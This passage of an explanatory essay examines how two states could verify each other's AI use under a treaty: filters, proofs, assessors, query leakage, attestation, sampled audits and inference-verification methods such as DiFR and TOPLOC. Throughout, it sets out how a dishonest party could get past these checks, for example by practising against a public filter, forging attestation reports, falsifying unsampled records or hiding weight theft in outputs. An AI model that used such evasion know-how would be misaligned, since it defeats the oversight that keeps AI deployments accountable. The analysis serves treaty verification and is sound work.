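The filters were much less reliable than the proof. One of them, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe messages in a test set, and 41 per cent of its warnings were false alarms. If it caught the same share of the rival's 200 requests, it would stop 108 of them, and the model would have to refuse nearly all the rest. A dishonest developer could also practise getting past the filter, because it is public. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising such a proof as evidence of safety. A treaty that names a filter also needs a rule for how well the filter must work.

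### Assessors who can't forget

People are better suited to reading plans than to reading most of what an AI company produces. Nobody can usefully read a trillion weights, but Harack and colleagues think human assessors could find problems in something as short as an inference plan. A careful reader would probably notice the exemption for one laboratory. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine sensitive source code in tightly controlled rooms. In the double-blind test of Google's Gemini model, staff of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute judged the model's answers themselves.

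Human assessors will remember the plan afterwards. Harack and colleagues suggest having them work in a neutral data centre, where they would see only what the Prover had agreed to show them and would send out one bit per judgement. They might then have to accept a ban on working for any government or leading AI company for some years. In an extreme case, they might have to live at an isolated site for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations. Assessors could read the most sensitive material early in their careers and less sensitive material later, so they would have useful work while the restrictions lasted.

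If a plan is short enough for assessors to understand, they can also memorise details such as "Model 17, Hall 31, 3 million tokens" and pass them on. The states could reduce this risk by letting the program check those fields and showing the assessors only the system prompt and the rules for users. Even these might reveal what the analysts work on, so it would make sense to involve people only when a program couldn't settle the question.

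A zero-knowledge proof can't simply replace the assessor. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, study claims whose truth depends on an outside source, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory experiment. They prove that no method can verify all such claims in zero knowledge, even if the verifier has far more time than the original calculation took.

The proof uses a huge table of random bits. The prover claims that one row contains only zeros but wants to keep that row's location secret. Both sides can look up entries, but the verifier can confirm the claim only by looking at that row, which reveals the secret. Similarly, a rival that wanted an expert's opinion on the ministry's plan would have to show the expert the plan.

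The result rules out a general method, but proofs may still be possible for some particular rules. Chiesa and colleagues also show that proofs become possible if the outside source signs its answers. An assessor could read the plan and sign a statement that its purpose is acceptable. The ministry could then prove that it holds such a signature for the plan behind C without revealing anything else. But the assessor would still have to read the plan, and the rival would have to trust the assessor's judgement.

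An AI judge with published weights avoids this, because running it is an ordinary calculation. The ministry could run the judge itself and prove the verdict in zero knowledge, though such proofs take a lot of computation for language models. No person would have to read the plan, but the ministry could still try out plans on the judge beforehand.

### Counting the bits

Even a perfect judge reveals something with each verdict. A series of k yes-or-no verdicts has 2^k possible outcomes, so it reveals at most k bits about the plan. Identifying the ministry's plan takes 26 bits, so 26 well-chosen questions would be enough, even without physical side channels.

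Most verdicts reveal much less than a full bit because the rival can guess them in advance. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) defines a program's leakage as the entropy of its output, a measure of how uncertain an observer was about the output beforehand. If the rival thinks a plan has a 99 per cent chance of passing, the average leakage is

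−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

A failure reveals far more than this average, and a pass reveals less. *On the Compositionality of Dynamic Leakage* (2019) discusses measures of what a single observed output reveals, one of which depends on how unlikely that output was. By that measure, a pass reveals about 0.015 bits, which is almost nothing, and a failure reveals about 6.6 bits, enough to rule out 99 per cent of what the rival had thought likely.

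The ministry risks revealing much more if the rival can change the rule before each check. Suppose the plan also limits the tokens in a single request to a secret whole number between 1 and 2^20 (1,048,576), and that number is 300,000. Before each check, the rival proposes a new ceiling at the midpoint of the values still possible.

| Check | Proposed ceiling | Verdict | Values that remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
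| 1 | 524,288 | Compliant | 1 to 524,288 |
| 2 | 262,144 | Not compliant | 262,145 to 524,288 |
| 3 | 393,216 | Compliant | 262,145 to 393,216 |
| 4 | 327,680 | Compliant | 262,145 to 327,680 |
| 5 | 294,912 | Not compliant | 294,913 to 327,680 |

Each check halves the range, so after 20 checks the rival knows the exact limit. All 20 verdicts are correct, and nobody has attacked the machine or broken the encryption.

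The number of questions a rival needs to learn a secret depends on how much each answer reveals. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), a study of attacks on language models, gives the minimum as the information sought divided by the information in each answer. A 20-bit secret takes at least 20 one-bit answers, or about 250 if the rival is already 99 per cent sure of each verdict. If the program could also answer "unsure" or "error", each answer could carry two bits, and 10 might be enough. A score such as "193 of 200 refused" has 201 possible values and could reveal up to 7.7 bits.

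*AuditLock* (2026) reports simulations of an attacker who receives numerical answers. With 200, 400 and 800 hidden labels, the attacker recovered every label after asking 0.6 questions per label, or 120 questions for 200 labels. The paper recommends counting and capping the questions, and treating an audit as used up after it has given exact answers to about half as many questions as there are labels.

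The rival has its own reason to want a cap on how many plans the ministry can submit. Without one, the ministry could adjust its filter slightly each time and use the verdicts to work out the secret requests. It would eventually have a filter that passed this test but perhaps few others.

### Keeping the questions under control

Fixed rules are the simplest defence. If the ceiling for a request stays at 500,000 tokens, the first verdict shows that the ministry's limit is no higher, and checking the same plan again reveals nothing more. The states could still change the rules, but only by an agreement that applied to both.

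Secret tests complicate this, because the rival could hide a different question in each new set of requests. It could commit to using one set for a year, much as the two states commit to their rules in R. But the longer it kept the same set, the more likely the ministry would be to learn its contents.

The states should also allow only one verdict per commitment, covering all the rules together. Separate verdicts on the ministry's four rules could reveal four bits instead of one. This restriction isn't enough by itself, because a new commitment may contain the same secret as the last one. A ministry that adjusts its model every week will submit a new plan each time, perhaps with the same limit of 300,000 tokens. If the rival could change the ceiling every week, it would find that limit in 20 weeks.

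The states therefore need a query budget for each secret as well as each plan, and they would have to set it according to the size of the secret. Revealing five bits would leave 32,768 possible values for the limit on a request, but only about 60 of the 2,000 combinations of model and hall. Harack and colleagues suggest that a treaty could limit the number and complexity of a state's declarations to stop it from overwhelming the verification system. The same clause could also limit the number of queries.

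The ministry can enforce the budget itself, because no check can start until it releases the key to its plan. But if it refused only when its plan would fail, the rival would learn as much from a refusal as from a failure. So it should decide whether to allow a check by looking only at the rule, before comparing the rule with its plan.

The limit on faults that Cankaya proposes has a weakness, because several faults can reveal more than one bit each if the rival can choose when they happen. Suppose the three computers in the audit room check an unchanged plan 100 times, and the treaty tolerates up to 2 faults. The rival's computer has read the plan and can choose which checks to spoil. It has

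1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051

possible patterns to choose from, enough to send about 12 bits. Identifying the model and the hall takes only 11.

Limiting the number of checks would therefore protect the ministry better than limiting only the faults. With one check per plan, the rival's computer could reveal only one bit by causing a fault. But some faults will be genuine, and the states would then want to repeat the check. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from such failures and retries would be acceptable. The acceptable amount may be close to zero for a secret like the hall number, which the ministry could change only by moving its work to another building.

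## Is the approved plan the one that runs?

A ministry whose plan has passed could still let its analysts in Hall 31 use 8 million tokens a day instead of the approved 3 million. The two states therefore need a way to tie the plan's commitment, C, to the machines that serve the analysts. The ministry could get around every known way of doing this, so the states also need to check afterwards what those machines did.

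### Tying the commitment to production machines

Harack and colleagues describe three ways to show that production machines have loaded the right plan. One is to commit to all the data entering them, perhaps with the hashing gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose. The ministry sends P and r into Hall 31, and the gateway gives the rival a hash of that traffic. Later, on a machine both sides trust, the ministry opens the traffic and shows that it contains the P and r used to make C.

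This proves that the approved plan entered the hall, but the machines may not run it. The ministry could have stored another plan on a disk before anyone switched on the gateway, so the states would have to inspect or wipe the machines before then. The states would also need gateways in all 50 declared halls, each sending hashes at the same steady rate. Otherwise the rival could work out from the traffic which hall the ministry uses.

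Attestation can cover the program that applies the plan as well as the plan itself. Each production machine loads an agreed serving program, which checks P and r against C and then refuses any request the plan doesn't allow. For example, when an analyst reaches 3 million tokens, the program stops answering them until the next day. The chips sign a report containing C and the program's measurement.

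The weak point is the ministry's physical control of the machines. Checking a plan takes one guarded machine, but the ministry may run its models on thousands, in its own buildings and with its own technicians. Researchers with that kind of access have stolen attestation keys and forged reports. The program also has to keep track of each analyst's total across many machines. If the ministry could replace the totals every afternoon with an encrypted copy saved that morning, its analysts would never reach the limit.

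The states could also lock the hardware until it receives a signed plan. The plan-check machine would sign only plans that pass, so a plan that failed couldn't start. But in 2025 Harack and colleagues noted that reliable licensing systems for chips didn't yet exist. The lock would also be in the ministry's building, where its engineers could try to remove it. Even an unbreakable lock would worry the ministry, because whoever controls the signing key could switch off its AI in a crisis. Licences that last for months would reduce that danger, but they could also let a plan keep running for months after the states banned it.

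### Checking now or checking later

A check during inference can stop a forbidden answer before the analyst sees it. But it slows every request, and any secret test has to be on the ministry's own hardware, where the ministry might read it.

A check after inference can be much more thorough, but it can only find a violation that has already happened. The ministry commits to the record of each exchange as it happens and keeps the text. The rival later picks some records, and the ministry opens them in a secure facility, which tests them against the plan.

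The states can also choose how long to wait. If the ministry has to open records after a day, some of the analysts' questions will concern operations still in progress. After a year most will be less sensitive, but the rival may learn a year late that someone used the model to design a weapon. The states could set different delays for different rules. A check of the daily token limit reveals little and could run the next morning, while checks that require reading the text could wait.

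Delay also has one advantage for the rival. Cankaya points out that inspectors can recheck old records with newer software, so a cheat has to anticipate detection methods that don't exist yet. The commitments stop the ministry from rewriting the records in the meantime.

### How many records to check

Suppose the ministry's analysts have a million exchanges with the model each day, and a fraction p of the records is false. A randomly chosen record is genuine with probability 1 − p. The chance that k random checks all land on genuine records is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

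1 − (1 − p)^k

If the ministry falsifies 0.1 per cent of its records and the rival checks 3,200, this comes to

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.96

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula. As long as the total is much larger than the sample, 3,200 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million.

| Random checks | 1% of records false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
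| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,200 | Over 99.9% | 96% | 27% |
| 32,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 96% |

These figures assume that a check never misses a false record. If checks missed half of the false records, the 96 per cent would fall to 80 per cent.

Rerunning AI exchanges to check them takes a modest amount of computing. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* considers 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each, with a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Counting only the raw arithmetic, about three high-end server processors could rerun them all in a day. Imitating a GPU's rounding in software would raise that to 30 or more processors.

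Random checks are far worse at finding a single bad record. If one of a million exchanges is false, 3,200 checks have a 0.32 per cent chance of finding it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) likewise notes that spot checks of model files are weakest when an attacker has changed only one part. The method in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proves randomly chosen pieces of a model's calculation, has a similar limit. If one of 161 pieces is false, three random picks have a 1.9 per cent chance of finding it.

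This is a serious weakness for rule 3, because even one exchange might help someone build a biological weapon. The treaty could require a filter to read every exchange, and the rival could use random checks to confirm that the filter ran. For rule 4, each record should cover one user's whole day, since no single exchange would show that an analyst had gone over the limit.

### Why the rival chooses last

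If the ministry knew in advance which 3,200 records the rival would check, it could keep those accurate and falsify any of the other 996,800. So it must commit to its records before anyone picks the sample. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced fine-tuning, seals a record of each training step and only then draws random numbers to decide which steps to repeat. Song gets a similar effect without waiting for the other side. Which calculations are checked depends on a hash of the whole visible answer, so the provider can't alter a word after seeing the sample.

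The ministry might claim to have lost an incriminating record, so the rival should count a missing record as a failed check. The ministry could also leave an exchange out of the records. Sampling can't reveal this, because the rival can only sample records the ministry has committed to. The states would need something like the gateway to show that every answer leaving the hall has a record.

They should also release one verdict for the whole sample. With a separate verdict on each record, 3,200 checks could reveal up to 3,200 bits a day.

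### When a cheat wants to stay hidden

Sampling works only if the ministry cares about getting caught. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell described this kind of opponent in a 2010 paper on "covert adversaries", which are willing to cheat, but not if they will probably be caught. Cryptographers had mostly designed protocols either for parties that follow the rules but try to learn too much, or for parties that will do anything. A protocol for covert adversaries needs to guarantee only a certain chance of detection, which takes much less work than making cheating impossible.

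The less likely detection is, the larger the loss from getting caught has to be to deter cheating. If the chance of detection is 96 per cent, the loss has to be only slightly larger than the gain from cheating. For a single false record among a million, the chance is 0.32 per cent, and the loss has to be more than 300 times the gain. If the ministry falsified one record every day for a year, the chance that the rival would find at least one would rise to about 69 per cent. Deterrence therefore works best against cheating that has to continue for a long time.

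The model fits poorly if the ministry no longer needs to hide violations. A state that is about to leave the treaty or start a war may not care what an audit finds next month. False alarms would also weaken deterrence. If 1 per cent of honest records failed the test by accident, 3,200 checks a day would produce about 32 false alarms, and the ministry could blame any real violation on the same fault.

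### Why the same request can get a different answer

Accidental failures are common because rerunning a language model often gives different text. Some of the variation is deliberate. The model scores every possible next token, and the program uses random numbers to choose among the likely ones. Another machine can repeat those choices if it uses the same seed, the number that starts the random sequence.

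Rounding causes the rest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same input over 1,000 runs with the random choice turned off. Servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group, which varies with demand, can affect the rounding. Once one word changes, the words after it may change too. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found that the size of the group mattered but the words in the other requests didn't.

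Checking the model file has a similar problem. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* found that compressing the same model on different computers can produce files with different hashes, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. In the format it tested, a verifier who tolerated these differences might miss changes affecting 0.02 to 0.2 per cent of the weights.

### DiFR and TOPLOC

DiFR compares the provider's text with the text a trusted copy of the model would generate using the same seed. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues tested most, the program adds seeded random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The trusted copy adds the same noise, so only differences in the model's calculation can change the choice.

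The trusted copy reads the finished answer in one pass, which typically has three to five times the throughput of writing it token by token. At each position it predicts the next token from the provider's own text so far, so an early mismatch doesn't spoil everything after it. More than 98 per cent of tokens match in honest runs. An honest answer of 300 tokens could therefore contain a few mismatches, and DiFR has to measure how bad each one is. The measure is

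gap = total score of the trusted copy's choice − total score of the provider's token

The gap is zero if the tokens match and small if rounding changed the choice between two nearly tied tokens. A token to which the trusted copy assigns a very low probability gives a large gap. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs.

In a treaty, the ministry must not choose the seed freely, or it could try thousands of seeds until it got the answer it wanted. The states could derive each seed from the request's number and a random value that both sides helped choose.

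*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal numbers instead of its choice of words. Rounding affects large values less than small ones, so TOPLOC records the 128 largest in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens. It stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes instead of the 262 kilobytes needed for the full set. The verifier reruns the model and counts how many of the 128 values have a different exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. Honest runs on different GPUs and software gave at most 28 mismatches, below the threshold of 38. When the researchers secretly changed the system prompt, for example by telling the model always to praise tacos, there were at least 67.

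| Method | Result in tests | What may get past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DiFR, comparing tokens | Near-perfect detection of a model compressed to 4 bits per weight, within 300 tokens; 1,000–5,000 tokens for subtler compression | A few altered words in a large batch |
| DiFR, comparing internal fingerprints | Near-perfect detection of the 4-bit model within 2 tokens | Text that the model didn't choose |
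| TOPLOC | No false positives or negatives for changed models, prompts or precision | Text written by a smaller model; slight changes to the prompt or weights |

Karvonen and colleagues compared the methods at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, using about a million tokens for each of nine configurations of three models. When they accepted several kinds of hardware as honest, the basic token method failed to detect two small changes to how one model selected words. It detected them when the verifier used the same setup as the provider. They also found that TOPLOC's single threshold doesn't reliably detect compressed models.

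A more basic problem for a treaty is that methods comparing internal numbers show that the approved model processed a text, but not that it generated it. The ministry could produce a forbidden answer by some other means, run the approved model over it and record genuine numbers. Comparing tokens with a fixed seed does show that the model generated a large batch of text, but it may still miss one dangerous answer among thousands that the model did generate.

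Both methods also require the verifier to have the model's weights. The rival can't have Model 17's weights, so the comparison would have to run in the secure facility. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test their method with speculative decoding, a common way to save time in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. Ong and colleagues say TOPLOC can't detect a provider that uses the small model's text and the large model's numbers.

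*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC while training a model on computers that the organisers didn't trust. The computers' owners earned rewards for valid work, faced penalties for invalid work, and didn't know which batches the organisers would check. This is a way to deter a covert adversary, though with much less at stake than in a treaty.

### Making the answers match exactly

If honest reruns always matched, a single mismatched token would show that something had gone wrong. Work published in 2026 offers two ways to make honest reruns match every time.

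The ministry can record the conditions that affect rounding, so that a verifier can reproduce the same rounding. The program in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* does this for four types of NVIDIA GPU. In one test of the attention part of a small model, all 71 million intermediate values matched. Most leading models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and the program doesn't yet cover these. Some compressed models also use operations whose order varies from run to run, so no record would help.

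*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a longer list of things to record, including driver versions, the contents of temporary memory and the order of requests. According to the paper, even recording everything on the list doesn't guarantee a match, but it makes the cause of a mismatch easier to find.

The other approach is to make the answer independent of these conditions. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text at normal speed, reruns it in blocks of fixed size and releases only the text that the rerun reproduces. *Vosti* (2026) fixes the GPU routines in advance and includes computer-checked proofs that grouping and scheduling don't change the result. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) replaces rounded decimals with whole numbers and gets identical results from a small model on an Apple chip and an AMD server processor. Cankaya and colleagues note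 that the Chinese company DeepSeek already uses repeatable routines in its V4 model, reportedly with little loss of speed.

Recording the conditions can help the states detect undeclared requests. If the ministry secretly adds its own requests to a group of declared ones, the rounding may change and reveal them. Routines that round the same way whatever the group's size remove this clue. The states might therefore prefer software whose rounding varies with the group's size, or find another way to account for the computing power.

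Instead of requiring an exact match, *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the provider prove, for a sample of requests, that its calculation stayed within an agreed distance of the full-precision model. This avoids arguments over harmless rounding, but a dishonest provider could still make changes that stay within the agreed distance.

### What happens outside the plan

Even a perfect record of the model's work in Hall 31 leaves out the work of its outside tools. Suppose the model sends a question to a search program, which passes it to a second AI in an undeclared building. The ministry records the reply as input, and the rerun matches perfectly. Model 17 has used 2,000 tokens, but the second AI may have used 50 million. Ansari observes that a modest model can become a powerful agent when given tools and lasting memory. A plan for such an agent would have to list the permitted tools, and each tool that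 ran an AI model would need its own plan.

The ministry may have kept a copy of its model from before the treaty, which it could run elsewhere and fine-tune to remove the safeguards. Rerunning the model to check its answers wouldn't prevent this, though it could slow a thief who hides the model's weights in those answers. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that such checks could slow the theft by a factor of more than 200. In their example, copying a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. To rule out a copy kept by the ministry, the states would have to control the model from the time it was trained.

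The four views on hardware differ in how much they help with tools and copies.

| Approach | Copied models | Outside tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential computing in commercial chips | Only attested machines get the key to the weights, but the ministry may have an older copy | Each tool's server can attest too, if it has a TEE |
| Neutral facility | A model trained and kept there is hard to copy, but a facility that only checks plans doesn't help | The states can install approved tools inside and block the rest |
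| No shared trusted processor | Limits on unexplained output slow down copying through the monitored connection | The gateway records what goes to a tool and what comes back, but not what the tool did |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The ministry can run a copy elsewhere without making any proofs | A proof covers the model's use of the reply, but the tool needs a proof of its own |

None of the four can find an undeclared machine. Electrical sensors can help with machines the rival already knows about, but not with those in a building it hasn't found. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current flowing to an NVIDIA GPU to test whether the GPU is doing its declared work, including when someone has hidden training inside ordinary inference.

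States could look for hidden buildings by their unusual electricity use or heat, but Ansari notes that states can't tell AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling by power use alone. Baker and colleagues add whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff, which don't need complicated new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal those people are.

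States could also track the chips themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes agreements that set a threshold of computing power and verify everything above it. It leaves consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors for further research. The threshold would have to be very low to stop someone from running a trained model. If a country had a million AI chips and inspectors could account for 99.9 per cent of them, the missing thousand would fill 125 eight-GPU servers. Eight recent GPUs have enough memory for a model with more than a trillion weights, so each server could run such a model without an approved plan.
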